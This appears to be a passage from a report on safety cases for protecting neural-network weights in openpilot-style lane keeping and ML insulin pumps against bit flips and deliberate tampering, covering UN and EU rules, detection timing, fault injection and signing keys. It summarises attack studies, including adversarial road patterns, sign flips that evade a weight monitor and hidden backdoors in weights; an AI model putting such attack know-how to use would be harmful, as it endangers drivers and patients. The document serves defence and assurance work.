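Both versions depend less on pass-or-fail tests than older vehicle rules do. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, Japan's representative told the forum that they rely more on the company's safety management system, the safety case and on-road monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summary also lists virtual, track and real-world tests.

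The safety benchmark is a competent human driver, and cars can easily meet it for random bit flips. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which at an average of 30 mph is roughly 360 deaths per billion hours of driving, or 360 FIT. A car that keeps dangerous hardware failures below 10 FIT adds little to that rate. An attack on a whole fleet could exceed the benchmark within hours, and averages from past driving would not predict it.

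For cybersecurity, the new rules follow Regulations 155 and 156, according to AUTOCRYPT. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would ask carmakers to report any identified cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit (ECU), replacing the narrower "safety-relevant ECU compromised". This would help with altered weights, because a company may learn that its memory is vulnerable long before it can prove that someone exploited it.

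In the United States, the Global Technical Regulation has no effect until NHTSA turns it into federal rules. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that the regulation is a framework built around the safety case rather than a single performance limit. The US does not apply Regulation 155, so in writing an American version NHTSA would also have to decide what security evidence a safety case needs. NHTSA already requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, under an order it first issued in 2021. In September 2025 it announced plans to adapt several standards that assume a human driver.

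The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, initially limited to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. A different UN regulation, No. 171, has covered supervised assistants, the category closest to openpilot, since September 2024.

### Vehicles and the EU AI Act

The AI Act lists the EU's vehicle approval laws among older product rules to which most of the Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly. Article 15, which would require a medical device's AI to resist attempts to alter it, therefore doesn't directly bind carmakers.

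The Act instead amends the vehicle laws. When the European Commission writes new detailed rules under those laws for AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, including those on robustness and cybersecurity. Such rules could require carmakers to protect a driving network's weights. Until the Commission writes one that does, Regulation 155 is the main legal reason for a carmaker in the EU to consider weight tampering.

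## How a manufacturer argues that a product is protected

The new UN rules for automated driving and the American standard UL 4600 both rely on a safety case. According to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), a safety case contains a main claim, usually divided into smaller claims, as well as evidence and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. The paper also says that regulators such as the FDA encourage medical device makers to use such cases.

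The manufacturer of the insulin pump in the earlier example could claim that the pump never doses from a changed network. The evidence is the test that flips every bit, one at a time. The argument is that the hash covers every parameter, so a pump that passes this test should also catch combinations of flips. In a good safety case, the manufacturer also states the remaining doubt and the part of the design that deals with it. Here, a bit could flip between the check and the calculation, and the dose limit deals with that.

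Carmakers should start the argument early because it determines which tests they need. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the argument as the starting point of the AI safety lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in vehicles. The specification has a separate clause on the subject, including the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments.

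### Published safety cases

The closest published example for corrupted weights is a prototype from a team mostly at Intel. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that image classifiers with 32-bit weights can tolerate random bit flips. For each type of fault, they calculate

risk = P(failure) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))] × severity

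and add up the results. Each factor except the failure rate, which they treat as fixed, becomes a claim with its own evidence:

- Detection: a monitor that looked for unusually large values inside ResNet-50 caught 99.7% of the wrong answers that single weight flips caused.
- Mitigation: with ten flips in sign or exponent bits, at least half of the answers were wrong. Setting the unusually large values to zero reduced this to about 1%.
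- Severity: on traffic-camera images, the protection reduced dangerous mistakes, such as labelling a pedestrian as background, about as much as harmless ones.

With 99.7% detection and 99% mitigation, the bracket comes to 0.013, so about 1.3% of faults would still cause a loss. This figure is an average over random flips, and nearly all the damage came from flips of the top exponent bit. An attacker would look for flips that the monitor misses. Two chosen sign flips can ruin the same network without increasing the magnitude of any weight, and the tests don't show whether the monitor would detect them. Geissler and colleagues also assume that the system has a fallback, or can rerun the network, when a calculation produces no valid number. Rerunning it would not help if the wrong weight were still in memory.

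*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian-detection network in SMIRK, an emergency braking system. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method that prescribes 34 documents for a machine-learning component. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. The safety case includes a monitor for images unlike the training data, but a corrupted weight can produce a wrong answer from an image that resembles the training data.

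*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) presents a detailed safety case for an insulin system that uses machine learning to predict blood sugar. Its template sensibly includes patient profiles, since hazard rates varied considerably between simulated patients.

Security cases are newer than safety cases. Mohamad, Åström and colleagues (2020), in *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles*, studied the needs of two large Swedish vehicle companies and called the state of the art "rather immature". Divided standards add to the difficulty. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a network that estimates battery charge, assigns the model to ISO/PAS 8800 and the non-AI parts to ISO 26262. A safety case for the weights has to cover both of these and the cybersecurity standard. No published safety case seems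 to cover both hardware faults and deliberate attacks for a complete product.

### A case for a lane-keeping system

Suppose a carmaker wants to show that no plausible change to the stored model leads to an unsafe manoeuvre that goes uncorrected. The driver supervises the system, which runs a 50 MB network on 20 camera frames a second. A separate microcontroller limits the system's commands.

The carmaker first has to define its terms. "Plausible" could cover all random faults and any change an outsider can make through the network connection, an update or another program. It could also cover a thief or mechanic who has the car for an hour, but exclude someone with a week and a laboratory. The carmaker has to put that exclusion in writing because a reviewer may reject it. "Unsafe" could mean moving a metre sideways or getting too close to the car ahead, and "uncorrected" could mean that neither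 the system nor the driver prevents this.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot change the model | Penetration tests, signature tests, the supplier's memory tests | The testers may have missed a route |
| The car detects a change in time | Timed fault-injection tests | Changes outside the data that the car checks |
| A wrong output cannot cause a violent manoeuvre | Tests of the microcontroller with extreme commands | A slow drift within the limits |
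| The car reaches a safe state | Simulated faults, tests with real drivers | An inattentive driver |

Signed updates, secure boot and separation between programs keep most attackers out. But this part of the manufacturer's case can never be complete, because no test can rule out an unknown software flaw. In the other three parts, the manufacturer therefore has to assume that someone has already changed the model.

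Detection has to be fast because a wrong weight affects every frame. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) reports that openpilot's limit on each steering change allows a single bad output to move the car at most 0.3 mm sideways at 45 mph. At full actuation, though, the car can move a metre in the 0.9 seconds given on comma's *Safety* page. If the sideways acceleration a is constant over that time, it is about 2.5 m/s². Suppose a fault steers at the limit for T seconds, and the repaired system then steers back just as hard. The car takes another T seconds to stop moving sideways, so it moves a total of

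½aT² + ½aT² = aT²

The movement stays below one metre if T, which includes both detection and repair, is less than 0.64 seconds. At the hashing speed assumed earlier, checking 5 MB of the model per frame can take 0.5 seconds to find a change, and loading and checking a clean copy takes another 0.15 seconds. The total of 0.65 seconds is just over the limit. Checking 10 MB per frame cuts T to 0.4 seconds and the movement to about 40 cm, but takes twice as much processing. If the network carries information over from earlier frames, the car also has to clear that information, or the error may continue after the repair.

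The microcontroller is the easiest part to test, because engineers can send it extreme commands without knowing which weight might cause them. comma's post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* even tells users to "feel free to mess with models" as long as they leave this part and the driver monitoring alone. A simulation in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this advice is too optimistic. The researchers changed the outputs of openpilot's network by amounts that printed patterns had caused in earlier studies, and corrupted weights could cause similar errors.

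Chen and colleagues copied the microcontroller's checks in software and added a simulated driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds. Without any protection, every run with an attack ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each set of protections prevented.

| Protection | Wrong distance to the car ahead | Wrong steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
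| Driver and command limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, limits and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Emergency braking that relies on the attacked data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |

The limits made almost no difference to the steering attacks, probably because most of the wrong commands were within the limits. Emergency braking prevented every collision with the car ahead when it had its own sensor, but it prevented fewer than one in five when it relied on the attacked data. A carmaker that counts emergency braking as a separate protection has to show that the braking does not use the same network.

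In the last column, adding the command limits alone reduced the figure from 69.2% to 38.3%, and adding emergency braking then raised it to about 50%. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' explanation that emergency braking, which had priority over the driver, caused the overall drop. The simulation may have applied the limits to the driver's own corrections, which a real car would not do.

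Closed-loop tests can also leave out a safeguard. In their 2022 study of openpilot, Zhou and colleagues explain that the microcontroller's checks do not run when openpilot is connected to the CARLA simulator. Zhao and colleagues used the same versions of openpilot and CARLA for their main bit-flip experiment and don't mention the microcontroller, so their high crash rates probably apply to a car without those checks. A carmaker would need to repeat such tests with the checks running.

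The safe state depends on whether the driver is engaged. According to comma's post, "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a supervised system. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for NHTSA, supports this only for an engaged driver. It rates a sudden loss of lane centring at safety level B for an engaged driver and at D, the strictest level, for a disengaged one. If the driver is disengaged, the car has to keep steering after a fault, for example by having three computers vote on each command. Voting works well against a random fault in one computer, but an attacker who can alter one copy of the model can probably alter all three.

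The driver is therefore the weakest safeguard. At the steering limit, the car would move nearly eight metres sideways in 2.5 seconds, so a driver who took that long to react could not correct the worst faults. In the simulated steering attacks, drivers who reacted within one second prevented 77.5% of accidents, while those who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. If the hash check misses a change, nothing else in this design reliably corrects it. A second lane detector with its own camera and memory would strengthen the case more than another check on the weights.

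The carmaker also can't multiply the failure rates of the four parts as if they were independent, because an attacker with full control of the operating system could change the weights and turn off any hash check that runs there in one step.

### What changes for insulin dosing

An insulin pump has time to check its whole network before each dose, so detection is the strongest part of the manufacturer's argument. A car has far less time to detect a fault before it causes harm. For the pump, the dose limit and the safe state are harder to justify.

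A cap on each dose is not enough. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by 50 mg/dL and the pump allows at most 0.5 units per dose. A corrupted network could give 0.5 units every five minutes, or six units in an hour, enough to lower blood sugar by 300 mg/dL. The limit has to take account of insulin that is still working in the body:

largest dose = (blood sugar − 100) ÷ 50 − active insulin

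At 200 mg/dL with 1.5 units active, the pump could give another 0.5 units. It would then have to wait until the insulin wore off or blood sugar rose. A real limit would also have to allow for meals and for the small amount of insulin the body always needs.

The dose limit should run on the pump rather than on the phone, where other apps might interfere with it. The hash has to cover the limit's settings too, which differ between patients.

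Unlike a car, which can stop at the roadside, an insulin pump cannot stay off, because the patient still needs insulin. If a corrupted network has just given too much, the pump should pause until the excess has worn off and then return to the pre-programmed rate. The manufacturer would need to test both responses overnight on a wide range of simulated patients, including some who have just eaten or exercised.

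The argument is weakest on underdosing, because a dose limit only prevents overdosing. If the hash check missed a change to the weights, the network could withhold insulin for hours while every command stayed within the limit. The pump therefore also needs a rule against underdosing, such as switching to the pre-programmed rate when blood sugar is high and rising but the network keeps withholding insulin. It also needs an alarm that does not depend on the network.

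### Producing the evidence

Fault-injection tests provide most of the evidence about whether a product detects faults and enters a safe state. *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (Beyer, Morozov and colleagues, 2020), written by a team that included engineers from Bosch, presents two tools that inject random faults into neural networks. Engineers also need to search deliberately for the most harmful changes to weights, biases and step sizes, and to repeat the search for every retrained model.

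Brewer and colleagues define each test by its goal, driving scenario, fault and expected safe behaviour. For the lane-keeping system, one test could be:

- Goal: the car stays within a metre of its course.
- Scenario: a left-hand bend at 35 mph, with a car ahead.
- Fault: the two bit flips that steer the car furthest to the right.
- Expected behaviour: the car detects the change and restores a clean model within 0.64 seconds.

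Outside penetration testers look for routes of attack that the designers overlooked. The manufacturer should give them several units, the design documents and a copy of the weights, since an attacker could extract the weights from a second-hand unit. If testers find nothing in two weeks without the documents, that is weak evidence that the product would withstand an attacker with six months, so the safety case should state how long the testers had and what they could access.

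A signature on an update protects a device only while the signing key stays secret. The manufacturer can keep the key in a security module that signs files but never reveals the key, and require two people to approve each release. Engineers also need a separate key for test versions, so that nobody can use a leaked test key to sign a model for customers. The device should reject altered files, and it should reject models for other products and old models with known weaknesses even if their signatures are valid. It also needs a way to replace a compromised key.

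Chip and memory suppliers have evidence that the manufacturer cannot easily produce itself, such as failure rates, the exact error-correcting code and the results of Rowhammer tests at high and low temperatures. The supply contract should require notice before the supplier changes the memory, because a new version with the same part number may behave differently. It should also require early warning of attacks. NVIDIA published its security notice about GPUThor 114 days after the researchers reported the attack, so a carmaker that relied on public notices would have had that much less time to respond.

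### Keeping the case valid after the sale

A device that repairs its AI model without recording the fault destroys evidence of the cause. Before reloading the model, the device should save the wrong values, their location, the time, the temperature and any recent memory errors, and later send this record to the manufacturer. The manufacturer can then compare the number of reported faults with the expected rate of random faults. The earlier estimate for a million cars was about 115 memory faults a year, or about two a week. Twenty faults in one week, all in the same model of car with the same app installed, would justify an investigation.

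The safety case should also list its assumptions and what the manufacturer will do if one of them fails.

| Assumption | What could void it | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| ECC corrects or reports every bit flip | An attack that causes several flips in one word | Check the model more often and disable outside programs |
| Only the manufacturer can sign a model | Theft of the signing key | Replace the key and check installed models |
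| The blood sugar alarm works without the network | An update that makes them share code | Withdraw the update |

After the immediate response, engineers have to find and retest every claim that relied on the failed assumption. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes work that connects monitoring to certification, so that a change in operating conditions triggers new evidence and a new safety evaluation. An update can make hash checks more frequent if the processor has spare capacity, but it can't add ECC to memory that lacks it. If no update can restore the argument, the manufacturer may have to disable the feature or replace the hardware.

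### Whether to spend the money now

One reason to spend money on defenses other than weight protection is that other attacks are easier. *Dirty Road Can Attack* describes how a pattern on the road surface can mislead a car's lane-keeping system without access to its computer. Ohemeng and Sheldon cite audits in which more than half of medical devices in use had known software vulnerabilities, which stayed unpatched for an average of 3.2 years. An attacker who already fully controls a driving computer also has little need to alter weights, because they can send steering commands directly.

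That last argument holds up well for an attacker who wants an immediate crash, but less well for one who wants to stay hidden, because a backdoor in the weights can leave every program intact and do nothing until its trigger appears. A successful method of altering a model could also work on every car with the same software and hardware, whereas a pattern on a road affects only the cars that drive over it.

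The main argument for acting now is that cars and pumps are easy to obtain and stay in use for years, and attacks can improve in that time as fast as they did on the A6000 graphics card.

Suppose better memory protection costs €5 per car for a million cars, and replacing their computers later would cost €500 each. Spending €5 million now pays off if the chance of needing the €500 million replacement exceeds 1%. That seems likely for a car that runs third-party apps on the same memory and may stay on the road for 15 years. For a pump that runs only its maker's software from flash, the chance may well be lower.

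Known software vulnerabilities should still come first, because attackers can exploit them today and a patch can often close them. Hardware is a separate decision, because the manufacturer has to choose it before production. The original design should include ECC, a separate microcontroller to enforce command limits, and spare processing time for hash checks, while more elaborate software defences can wait for an update. The microcontroller's independent limits deserve priority because they restrict the harm from a misleading road pattern, a random fault or a stolen password as well as from an altered weight.
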